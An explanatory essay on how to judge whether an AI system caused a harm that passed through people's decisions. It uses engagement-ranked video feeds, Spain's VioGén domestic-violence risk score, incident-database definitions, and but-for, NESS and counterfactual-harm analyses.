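# How to decide whether an AI system caused a harm when people acted on its output

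## Why harm that passes through people is hard to attribute

In a human-AI system, software produces outputs and people read and act on them, so the result depends on both. In a social media feed, for example, software orders the posts and users decide what to do about them. With a police risk score, software turns an officer's answers into a rating, and the officer decides how much protection to give. When such a system harms someone, any effect the software had on the victim passed through an intermediary, a person who could have decided otherwise. Attributing the harm therefore requires working out how the output affected that person's decision and how the decision affected the victim.

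*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, by Atherton and McGregor (2026), who edit this public archive of alleged harms, defines an AI system as a "technical or sociotechnical arrangement" that may include operators and workflows. The people involved can therefore count as part of the system. Under this definition, a harmful ranking or recommendation is enough to implicate a system.

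### From a ranked feed to an injury

Many large feeds use engagement ranking, which means ordering posts by how likely a user is to click, watch, like or reply. X, the former Twitter, has published much of its code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version back from the finished timeline. When a user opens the app, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, and a model estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement for each. X (2026) gives the next step in the notes to a later release:

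score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The size of the weights can reverse a ranking. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 set of weights in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, and another has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If likes and replies each count as 1, the first post ranks higher, with a score of 0.10 against 0.03. If a reply counts as 27, the second post ranks higher, with 0.29 against 0.10. The 2025 release leaves out the live weights, so outsiders can see which reactions the software predicts but not how much each one counts.

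The rest of the chain depends on the viewer. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy controls. The people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, for instance by liking them, but much more likely to receive them. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a review of this and later work, suggests that the feed responds to passive signals such as watch time. A viewer who lingers on a video out of worry or curiosity may therefore be shown more like it. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, about their experience of feeds full of eating-disorder content.

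An app designed to keep people on it shows a viewer a run of dieting videos, and she compares her body with the ones on screen, eats less, and falls ill. The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this sequence. In experiments, young women who watched pro-anorexia or dieting videos reported lower body satisfaction and self-esteem. It is still unclear whether sustained use makes an eating disorder worse, because few studies have followed TikTok users over time.

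### How people's reactions retrain the feed

A feed also changes in response to its users. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe the cycle: users' choices supply the data that train the recommender, the recommender influences their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. Engineers at ByteDance, the company that launched TikTok, have explained how they built such a loop. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, set out these steps:

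1. A log records each user action, such as a click or a like.
2. A joining program matches the action with the data behind the recommendation that prompted it. The pair becomes one training example.
3. A training machine reads the example and adjusts the model.
4. At intervals of minutes, the training machines push the changed parts of the model to the machines that serve users.

Continuous training of this kind is already in use. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes an advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that serves over 400 million users and trains continuously on what they see, click and watch.

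Because of the loop, the video that reaches one viewer depends partly on what strangers spent time watching earlier. Switching the ranking off for some users doesn't fully remove its influence, because they still see videos whose makers have learned what the ranking favours. *Social Physics* (2026) notes more generally that adaptive systems of this sort often act at scale without an untreated control group. The effect on individuals can also differ from the effect on the group. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, modelled the loop using retail and music-streaming data. In their model, as more people adopted recommendations, each person's consumption could become more varied while collective demand often concentrated on popular items.

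Official predictions can also affect the data used to make later predictions. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which police went each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The crime they reported there was fed back into the prediction. The software kept sending officers to the same districts, and the simulated distribution of crime drifted away from the historical one.

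### From a risk score to a killing

An official reads a risk score and somebody else bears the consequences, whereas with a feed the person who gets hurt is often the reader. Spain launched VioGén in 2007 to centralise domestic violence cases and predict further attacks. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) explains that police log details such as death threats or drug use, and the software calculates a score that guides the police response.

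In 2022 VioGén, Spain's domestic violence risk assessment system, rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. According to the New York Times account in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), the police accepted the rating and she went home with no further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody and went free the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. The link between the score and the harm is an omission by the police, who gave her no further protection, followed by a second human act, the murder.

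*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024) reports that police may overrule the VioGén risk score but, according to officials, accept it about 95% of the time. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had scored negligible or low risk. The score did not necessarily cause those 55 deaths, because if most women receive low scores, many of the deaths will be among them even when the score ranks risk correctly.

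The 95% acceptance rate doesn't show how often officers deferred to the score, because an officer who accepts a score may have reached the same view alone. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has done the studies that would show how VioGén influences police and courts (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*).

### Four questions about one injury

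In an invented case, a video feed ranks clips by predicted engagement and recommends a dangerous diet. Some viewers follow it. In a year, the diet injures 500 of every 100,000 users, including those who would have come across it somewhere else.

Whether the feed contributed to these injuries at all is a question about causes, and answering yes implies little else. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that an implicated system need not be solely responsible and that its developer need not have broken the law.

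How much the feed contributed is a separate question, and it can mean two things. One is how many of the 500 injuries would not have happened without the feed. The other is how large the feed's share is in one person's injury, compared with the shares of the clip's maker and the person who followed the diet. The feed could account for few of the 500 injuries and still have the largest share in each of those.

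Blame depends on what someone knew, or could have found out, and on what else they could have done. *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, describes an internal study by Meta, Instagram's owner. Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and sampled what they saw on Instagram over three months. Material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction, since unhappy teenagers might be seeking the material out. The study therefore does not establish whether Instagram contributed to harm, but it is relevant to blame because it is evidence of what Meta knew about the feeds of vulnerable users.

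Law and bargaining determine who must pay, and they can do so before the other three questions are answered. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle a case that 29 US attorneys general had brought over its protections for teenagers. Such a settlement doesn't establish whether Instagram injured any particular teenager.

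People who confuse what caused a harm with who is to blame or who paid for it make bad arguments both for and against the AI system being a cause. For example, they might argue that a feed did not cause a user to diet because the user chose to, which uses a point about blame to settle a question about cause. They might also argue that the feed did the damage because the company paid, which treats payment as proof of cause.

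### The but-for test and a three-variable model

To decide whether something contributed to a harm, lawyers and philosophers have long relied on the but-for test, which counts it as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Utrecht University's *Actual Causation & Responsibility* illustrates the test with a plastic bottle. Someone drops the bottle by a river, a waste collector walks past without picking it up, and it washes into the water. The bottle would have stayed out of the river if the person had not littered or if the collector had picked it up. Both the littering and the collector's failure to act therefore pass the test, and finding that one was a cause does not rule out the other.

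A causal model puts the same reasoning in a form that one can check. It consists of variables and of equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use such models because a dispute about harm cannot get properly started until the parties have made the causal structure explicit. The diet case needs three variables for each user, and each takes the value 1 for yes or 0 for no:

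- R: the feed recommends the diet video to this user.
- A: the user follows the diet.
- H: the user suffers an injury.

Suppose that a user follows the diet (A = 1) exactly when the feed recommends it (R = 1), and that everyone who follows it gets hurt (H = 1). The equations are A = R and H = A, and in the actual case all three variables are 1. To apply the but-for test to the recommendation, we set R to 0 and recalculate A and H from the same equations. Both become 0, so the recommendation was a but-for cause. To test the user's act, we return R to 1 and replace the equation for A with A = 0, as if the user had seen the video and ignored it. H is again 0, so the user's act was also a but-for cause.

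Other users need another equation for A:

| User | Equation for A | H with the recommendation | H without it | Is the recommendation a but-for cause of injury? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the diet only if the feed recommends it | A = R | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Would take up the diet in any case | A = 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Ignores all such advice | A = 0 | 0 | 0 | No injury occurs |

The 500 include two kinds of user, whose medical records may look the same. The second-to-last figure in each row distinguishes them, but it describes something that never happened.

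The model also fits the risk score. Let R stand for the low rating, A for the decision to give no protection and H for the killing. In Lobna Hemid's case, the rating passes the but-for test only if a higher rating would have led the police to protect her and protection would have stopped her husband. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A feed that retrains itself needs more variables, because today's action (A) affects tomorrow's output (R). Beckers and colleagues use models without causal loops, but giving each variable a date turns the loop into a sequence.

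R = 0 describes the comparison case, the situation without the system or with a different one, against which one judges what actually happened. For the diet video, it could mean the same feed with that video removed, a feed in date order, or no app at all, and a user might escape injury in one of these cases but not in another. The date-ordered feed is becoming a real option on Instagram, where, Hutchinson reports, teenagers in the US can switch from December 2026 to a chronological feed of only the accounts they follow. The choice of comparison also affects how one judges VioGén. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a series of low-risk ratings that ended in homicide, yet adds that nobody believes things would be better without the system. Both can be true because a tool can improve on having no tool and still fail women whom a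 better one would have protected.

### What makes the answer hard to reach

Some of the harm might have happened anyway. The user in the second row of the table is a clear example, and the teenagers in Meta's study who may have gone looking for the material are a real-world one. The but-for test can also miss a cause when two causes operate and each would have been enough alone (overdetermination), or when one does the damage before another can (preemption). If a user who got the diet from the feed on Monday would otherwise have got it from a friend on Tuesday, the feed fails the test even though the diet came from it.

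A person also chose to act, and the output influences some choices more than others. A Spanish judge told the BBC that VioGén is one of several elements in her assessment, and that she sometimes makes restraining orders for women it has rated at negligible or low risk. An officer who approves every score without checking it also makes a choice, but the score influences that choice far more. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain cite people in recovery who knew that an algorithm was selecting their videos and still struggled to avoid the harmful ones. The fact that they chose to watch doesn't settle how much the algorithm contributed.

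Harm is also hard to attribute when many people contribute to it. Someone made the diet video, engineers set the weights that ranked it, other viewers watched it long enough to push it up, and the injured user followed the advice. In one of the Spanish cases, reported by AlgorithmWatch, Itziar P. asked a court to forbid her children's father, Ricardo C., to visit them. The judge refused, relying on the low risk estimate from the police "among other reasons". Seven months later, in September 2018, he killed both girls while they were staying with him. The software, the police who passed on its estimate, the judge and the father were all involved, and the judge's other reasons make it uncertain whether a higher score would have changed the ruling.

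## Stating the harm, the system and the comparison

Someone who claims that VioGén contributed to the deaths of Itziar P.'s daughters might mean the risk software alone, or the software together with the police who passed on its estimate. They might be comparing what happened with a hearing at which the estimate was higher, or with one at which the judge had no estimate. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. So before anyone tests for causation, the claim has to specify what happened and to whom, what counts as part of the system, and what the comparison case is.

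### What happened and to whom

In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor give editors of the AI Incident Database five questions to ask before filing something as an incident:

1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that one can trace?
2. Can one identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI help to produce the harm, or is it merely part of the story?
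4. Did someone suffer harm, or come close to it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

When harm results from people acting on an AI system's output, the event includes what they did. Atherton and McGregor usually treat a chatbot's wrong answer as a product error or a warning sign if nobody relies on it. The answer becomes an incident when a concrete harm follows. In the diet case, "the feed recommended a dangerous diet" leaves out both the user's action and the harm, so a better statement would be "a user followed the recommended diet in March and went to hospital in May."

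Atherton and McGregor also want the description of the people harmed to match the real scope of the harm. For example, "women job applicants" may be accurate where "women" is too broad. This choice affects later comparisons, because injuries per 100,000 users are not comparable with injuries per 100,000 teenagers.

Dates can be harder to pin down. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. A comparison still needs a starting date. If engagement ranking has shaped a user's viewing tastes for five years, comparing it with a feed sorted by date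 from this January is different from comparing it with one sorted by date all along.

### Where the system begins and ends

Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include parts that involve no AI. For example, if a law firm connects a legal-research assistant to its drafting workflow, editors may treat the assistant and the workflow together as the system.

In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, set a stricter test. They require a direct link between the harm and the AI's own behaviour, so it isn't enough that the AI was part of a larger system that did the damage. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, although the train was AI-powered. They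 do count the 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised her late.

For a feed, which parts we count as the system can change whether we conclude that it caused harm. Suppose the feed's model correctly predicts that a worried viewer will watch the diet video to the end. The video reaches the top of her screen because engineers gave that prediction a large weight in the ranking. That weight is part of the feed but not the model, so someone who examines only the model will find no fault in it and may wrongly conclude that the feed is harmless.

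VioGén can similarly be defined as the software alone, or more widely to include the officers who read the rating and the rules that tie protection to it. The wider definition is closer to what a threatened woman faces, but "the system failed" could then mean either that the rating was bad or that an officer ignored a good one.

A vendor whose model predicts well has a reason to define the system as the model alone, and a person hurt by the whole procedure has a reason to define it more broadly. Either definition can be legitimate if it stays the same during the comparison. Someone who counts the officers as part of the system has to compare it with a different procedure, not just with the same officers reading a different score.

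### "In substantially the same way"

To decide whether a system is implicated, Atherton and McGregor's editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output or omission. A harmful ranking or recommendation can implicate a system, so a feed can be a cause even when its ranking worked exactly as its engineers intended.

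The database's wording makes the but-for test easier to pass. Suppose a user fell ill in May after following a diet from the feed. Without the feed, she would have followed a different diet from a magazine that autumn and had a milder illness. If the harm is defined as "an injury at some point this year", the feed fails the test, because she would have been injured anyway. Under the database's wording it passes, because her illness would not have come about in substantially the same way.

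Atherton and McGregor leave it to judgement how similar the harm would have to be without the system, and for feeds a great deal depends on that judgement. If a rival app would have shown her the same video in the same week, the harm would have occurred in much the same way, and an editor applying the rule literally would not implicate the feed that showed her the video.

### Harm spread thinly over many people

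The word "probably" creates another problem. Suppose the diet injured 500 users in a year, 400 of whom would have been injured even if the app had sorted posts by date, and no one can tell from the records which 400. For any one of the 500, the harm would probably have happened anyway, with a chance of four in five. An editor who judged the cases one at a time would therefore reject them all and miss the 100 injuries that the ranking caused.

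A study that counted those 100 injuries would also fit the database poorly. Atherton and McGregor file aggregate studies as "issues" when they report a pattern without identifying individual events. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) created this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* for a backlog of reports that did not fit the database's definition of an incident, which they called "eventy". Most of their examples were risks that nobody had yet seen cause harm, such as the finding that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software. They defined an issue as a harm that has "yet to occur or be detected", but the 100 injuries have already happened, and researchers have detected them statistically even though they cannot name the victims.

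The editors have faced this problem before. Paeth and colleagues reported that the database indexed harms to society at large, and that recommendation systems were a particular concern. One entry, Incident 348, covers a finding that YouTube disproportionately recommended election-fraud content to the users most sceptical of the election, although it was unclear whether any individual recipient had suffered harm. Under the 2026 rule, a similar study with no identifiable events would by default be classed as an issue.

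The rule makes sense for an archive of documented events, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the database as a complete count of AI harm. They also let an editor file a continuing harm as an incident if the source describes a bounded deployment and traceable decisions. But because of the rule, a feed's absence from the list of incidents is very weak evidence that the feed is safe.

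Gomez, Harré and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), when they tried a set of escalation rules on ten real and structured incidents. They found the but-for question "unanswerable at the individual interaction level" for psychological harm from talking to AI systems. They call such harms standing conditions, meaning continuing, mostly mild harms across a large population, with no clear start and no single incident to isolate. The rules caught this case only after the researchers grouped the interactions and assessed them together.

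Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm would trigger escalation. This method would catch a feed whose redesign raised injuries from 400 to 500 a year. It could miss a feed that had injured 500 people a year since its launch, because those injuries would already be in the baseline.

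A count of people in trouble doesn't measure how many of them the system harmed. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure shows how many vulnerable people the product reaches, but we can't tell from it how many of them would have been well without ChatGPT.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, has a definition with more room for thinly spread harm. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms include:

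- injury to the health of a person or of groups of people;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If the harm is only plausible, the OECD speaks of a hazard.

"Circumstance" can cover a feed that steadily injures people without any single identifiable event, and "indirectly" covers harm that passes through an intermediary. The OECD defines the system more narrowly than Atherton and McGregor do. Its definition covers a "machine-based system" that produces outputs such as recommendations or decisions, so the officer who reads a score is outside the system and links it to the harm.

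In practice, the OECD's monitor misses some harms that the OECD's definition covers. It starts from clusters of news articles that report the same event, which language models then sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, so a slow harm that never becomes a news story will not appear. The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly, which may help. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the reporting form, which has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the scope and scale of a harm, from individuals to whole societies, among the things that a good definition should capture.

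The OECD's phrase "leads to", however, contains no comparison. In some sense, using the feed led to all 500 diet injuries, including those of people who would have taken up the diet anyway. Hoffmann and Frase make two comparisons when they ask whether the harm would have occurred had the system "not been involved or behaved in a different way". As with VioGén, comparing the system with no system can give the opposite answer to comparing it with a better one.

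### Harm as being worse off than under a named alternative

In philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account makes the comparison part of the definition of harm. Under this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not been performed. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this definition into a formula, replacing the vague idea of the action not taking place with a specific alternative, which they call the default action. When judging whether a medicine harmed a patient, the default action might be giving a placebo. For a negligent doctor's decision, it would be following standard practice.

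For a finite list of possible outcomes, their formula is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *a* is the action that someone took, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. The default action is *ā*, and *y\** is an outcome that might have followed from it. *U* measures how well off the person is. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take what actually happened as given.
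2. List the outcomes that the default action might have produced, and give each a probability in the light of what happened.
3. For each of these outcomes, work out how much better off the person would have been. If she would have been no better off, enter zero.
4. Multiply each gain by its probability and add up the results.

Let *U* be 1 if a user avoids injury and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the feed recommended the diet, the user was injured, and there is a one-in-five chance that she would have avoided injury if the app had sorted posts by date. The harm is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. For the same user and injury, the harm would be 0 if the default were a feed that would certainly have shown her the same video with the same effect.

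The zero in step 3 keeps benefits from cancelling out harms. Richens and colleagues show why this matters with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered untreated, so 10% of all patients given the second treatment die because of it.

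They also prove that the average change in well-being equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Excess cases, the number of injuries with the system minus the number in the comparison case, are a net figure of the same kind. If engagement ranking yields 500 injuries and date order yields 400, there are 100 excess cases. Those totals are equally consistent with the ranking having injured 100 people and spared nobody, or having injured 130 and spared 30, for instance by not showing them a friend's post about the diet that date order would have shown.

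### Failing to help someone

The counterfactual comparative account has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call the omission problem. Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides against it. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Alice harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues solve this by measuring harm against a default action. Alice owes Bob nothing, so the default is that she keeps the clubs. She did keep them, so the harm is zero. If Alice were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and refusing would harm him. Beckers and colleagues get a similar result by setting a default level of well-being instead of a default action. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the waiter's income depends on tips, but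 not in a European country where nobody expects one.

Much of the harm that people attribute to AI systems consists of omissions, and these need the same treatment. When we say that the Madrid police harmed Lobna Hemid by giving her no further protection, we compare what they did with protecting her. That comparison is reasonable because protecting people from known threats is part of the police's job. The claim that a video app harms its users by failing to warn them about a diet is more contentious, because people disagree about what the app owes them.

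Using duties to set the default can make a disagreement about duty look like a disagreement about fact. Two people may agree on every figure for what would have happened with a warning and still dispute whether omitting it was a harm. It is clearer to report what a warning would have changed, and then to argue separately about whether the company had to give one.

### Preventing something worse

In another pair of cases from Richens and colleagues, Alice makes Bob worse off but saves him from something worse. In the robbery case, Bob has $2 and two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following him. Alice steals $1, which stops Eve from stealing both. In the shooting case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Most people feel that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. Yet the two cases have the same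 causal structure, so no formula based only on that structure can distinguish them.

Richens and colleagues reply by distinguishing total harm from direct harm. To measure total harm, they let everything respond to Alice's action, including Eve. Without Alice's theft, Bob would have lost $2, so the theft left him $1 better off and did no total harm. To measure direct harm, they hold Eve to what she actually did, which was nothing. Without Alice's theft, Bob would have kept his $2, so the theft cost him $1. They think direct harm is the relevant measure for the robbery and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired in order to change what Eve would do.

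A company can defend its feed in the same way. Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 users suffer an injury, but that without the feed they would move to a more dangerous app, where 550 would. The feed then prevents a net 50 injuries per 100,000 users. This is a serious defence if the company built the feed to draw people away from the dangerous app. If it built the feed to sell advertising, its position is closer to that of the thief who points out that someone else would have taken more.

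Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which paths to count gives the analyst much freedom to tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way of choosing. The objection is fair, and an analyst should at least say whether a figure for harm was calculated by letting other people and companies respond or by keeping their actions as they actually were.

### A hospital and a family choose different defaults

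Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute in which both sides could accept the same facts. A hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans and decide whether to recommend surgery. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a person had made the diagnosis.

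The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had made the diagnosis, and concludes that the system harmed the patient. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy available, and that one should therefore compare the death only with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

Both can have a point, as an invented example shows. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with operable tumours, doctors would miss 100 and the system misses 60. Doctors would also have missed 40 of those 60, but they would have caught the other 20.

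| | System finds the tumour | System misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors would find it** | 880 | 20 |
| **Doctors would miss it** | 60 | 40 |

Replacing doctors with the system means 40 fewer missed tumours, which supports the hospital's decision to adopt it. The system catches 60 patients' tumours that doctors would have missed but misses 20 patients' tumours that doctors would have caught, and the patient who died was probably one of the 20. The family is right that the system harmed this patient. The hospital's argument is about whether it was right to buy the system, which matters a great deal for blame but not for the question of harm to this patient.

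If the hospital's preferred default were "use the system", Richens and colleagues' formula would return zero harm for every patient, however many tumours the system missed. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and so did no harm, which is absurd. Richens and colleagues discuss nearly the same case and choose a different default. Someone who asks whether the treatment hurt the patient wants to know what would have happened without it, whatever the guidelines said.

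That reply preserves the formula, but it also shows how much the result depends on the choice of default. Neither team offers a general rule for choosing one. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever is asking the question, and Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about it.

### Four versions of the same year

The 500 diet injuries per 100,000 users occur in a year when the app ranks posts by engagement. Suppose we also know how many would have occurred that year in three other situations.

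| Comparison case | Injuries per 100,000 users | Excess cases | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same app sorts posts by date | 400 | 100 | What did this company's choice of ranking add? |
| The app closes and its users move to a rival | 480 | 20 | What difference does this one app make, with the rest of the market unchanged? |
| No app ranks by engagement | 300 | 200 | What does engagement ranking as a general practice add? |

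All three figures for excess cases can be true at the same time. Saying that the feed caused 20 injuries, or 200, is not a definite claim unless the speaker also names the comparison.

Date order suits people who are deciding how to build or regulate this particular app, because it changes only one design choice. It also suits a claimant who alleges that the design was at fault. A field experiment that reorders the feed for some users estimates something close to this figure. But the total of 400 depends on people staying with the app. If half of them found the date-ordered feed dull and left for the rival, and they were as prone to injury as those who stayed, the total would be 440 and the excess 60.

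Companies tend to prefer the comparison with a rival because it makes their own contribution look small. It is the right comparison for deciding whether to ban a single app, because a ban that sends everyone to a near-copy prevents few injuries. But it can miss harm that the feed caused, as Richens and colleagues show with another pair of thieves. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, yet Alice plainly harmed him. To count that harm, they compare what happened with a case in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve, as in reality, doesn't either. The equivalent for a feed is to remove the app while its users spend no more time on rivals than they really did. The table has no figure for that comparison.

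The flaw is easiest to see when every company uses the same defence. Suppose two companies each run an app with 100,000 users and the figures in the table. Each company points to the other and accepts 20 excess cases, or 40 in total. If both stopped ranking by engagement, there would be 400 fewer injuries, so there are 360 that neither company accepts.

Legislators and public health researchers have reason to use a world in which no app ranks by engagement as the comparison, since a law could bring it about. Critics of the industry also like this comparison because it gives the largest number, 200 injuries. That is 100 more than the comparison with date order on one app, and the extra 100 come from sources that the company doesn't control alone. Its users also open other apps, and they see videos whose makers have learned what ranking on other apps rewards. The company could have prevented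 at most 100 injuries by changing its own feed, so it would be a mistake to attribute all 200 to it on the ground that it could have prevented them.

### How a bad comparison shows

A comparison will always show no harm if its default includes the disputed conduct. For example, if a company's default is "a feed ranked in the way that is normal for the industry" and it ranks its own feed that way, the excess is zero whether the diet injures 500 people or 5,000. A quick check is to imagine the injuries doubling, because a comparison whose result couldn't change doesn't measure the harm.

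Other comparisons leave out an option that was available. Beckers and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Its rules allow ten seconds for a driver to take over, so it steers into a safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and he is injured. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured him more severely. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If he really could have, the comparison should include alerting him, and by that comparison the car harmed him. Similarly, a company that compares its ranked feed only with having no app leaves out a feed sorted by date.

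Comparing the feed with no app also changes too many things at once. A user without the app doesn't see the diet video, but she also loses messages from her friends and may sleep more. If she is healthier, the difference is an effect of the whole app, and attributing it to the ranking requires further evidence.

Someone can also calculate a figure correctly and then use it to answer the wrong question. The 20 excess cases are a good reason to doubt that banning one app would help much, but they aren't evidence that engagement ranking is nearly harmless, because the rival in that comparison also ranks by engagement.

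## Testing for causation when the harm would have happened anyway

Once the harm, the system and the comparison are fixed, the obvious next step is the but-for test. A recommendation that fails this test may still have caused the harm, because something else might have caused the same harm without it. This is common with feeds, since a popular clip circulates on several apps at once.

### Two feeds show the same clip

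A user has two video apps on her phone. One evening both show her the same diet clip, and the next morning she starts the diet, which injures her. Seeing the clip once would have been enough to persuade her. This is overdetermination, and it needs three variables:

- F₁ = 1 if the first app's feed shows her the clip.
- F₂ = 1 if the second app's feed shows her the clip.
- H = 1 if she follows the diet and suffers an injury.

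The equation is H = max(F₁, F₂), so she gets hurt if at least one feed shows her the clip. In the actual case, all three variables are 1.

To run the but-for test on the first feed, we set F₁ to 0. F₂ is still 1, so H is still 1, and the first feed fails the test. The second feed fails for the same reason. Yet if we set both to 0, she is unhurt. Each company can truthfully say that she would have suffered the same injury without its feed. If that were enough to rule out causation, neither feed would count as a cause of her injury, even though it plainly came from the clip they showed her.

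### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers have a test for such cases. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described it in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright later worked it out in detail under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, restates it for a legal audience. In outline, one applies it like this:

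1. Take only conditions that actually existed.
2. Find a set of them that includes the suspected cause and is sufficient for the harm.
3. Remove the suspected cause from the set. If what remains is no longer sufficient, the suspected cause was a cause.

For the first feed, the set can contain just one condition, that this feed showed her the clip. That condition is sufficient for the injury, and removing it leaves an empty set, which is not, so the first feed was a cause. The second feed was a cause for the same reason. The but-for test gave a different answer because it requires us to keep the rest of the situation fixed, including the other feed, while NESS allows us to leave the other feed out of the set.

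### One feed shows it at eight, the other would have at nine

Now change the evening. One feed shows her the clip at eight. She starts planning the diet and never opens the rival app, where the same clip was waiting at the top of her feed. If she had not seen it at eight, she would have opened the rival at nine and watched it there. This is preemption, and the model needs a variable for the viewing that never took place:

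- E = 1 if the feed shows her the clip at eight.
- Q = 1 if the rival has the clip waiting for her.
- N = 1 if she watches the clip on the rival at nine.
- H = 1 if she follows the diet and suffers an injury.

N is 1 only when Q = 1 and E = 0, and H = max(E, N). In the actual case, E = 1, Q = 1, N = 0 and H = 1.

The eight o'clock feed fails the but-for test because setting E to 0 makes N equal 1, so H stays at 1. It passes NESS because showing her the clip was sufficient for the injury. NESS is harder to apply to the rival, which had the clip ready and which she usually opened at nine if nothing else had caught her attention. Those facts can also look like a sufficient set, which would make the rival a cause of her injury even though it hadn't shown her anything.

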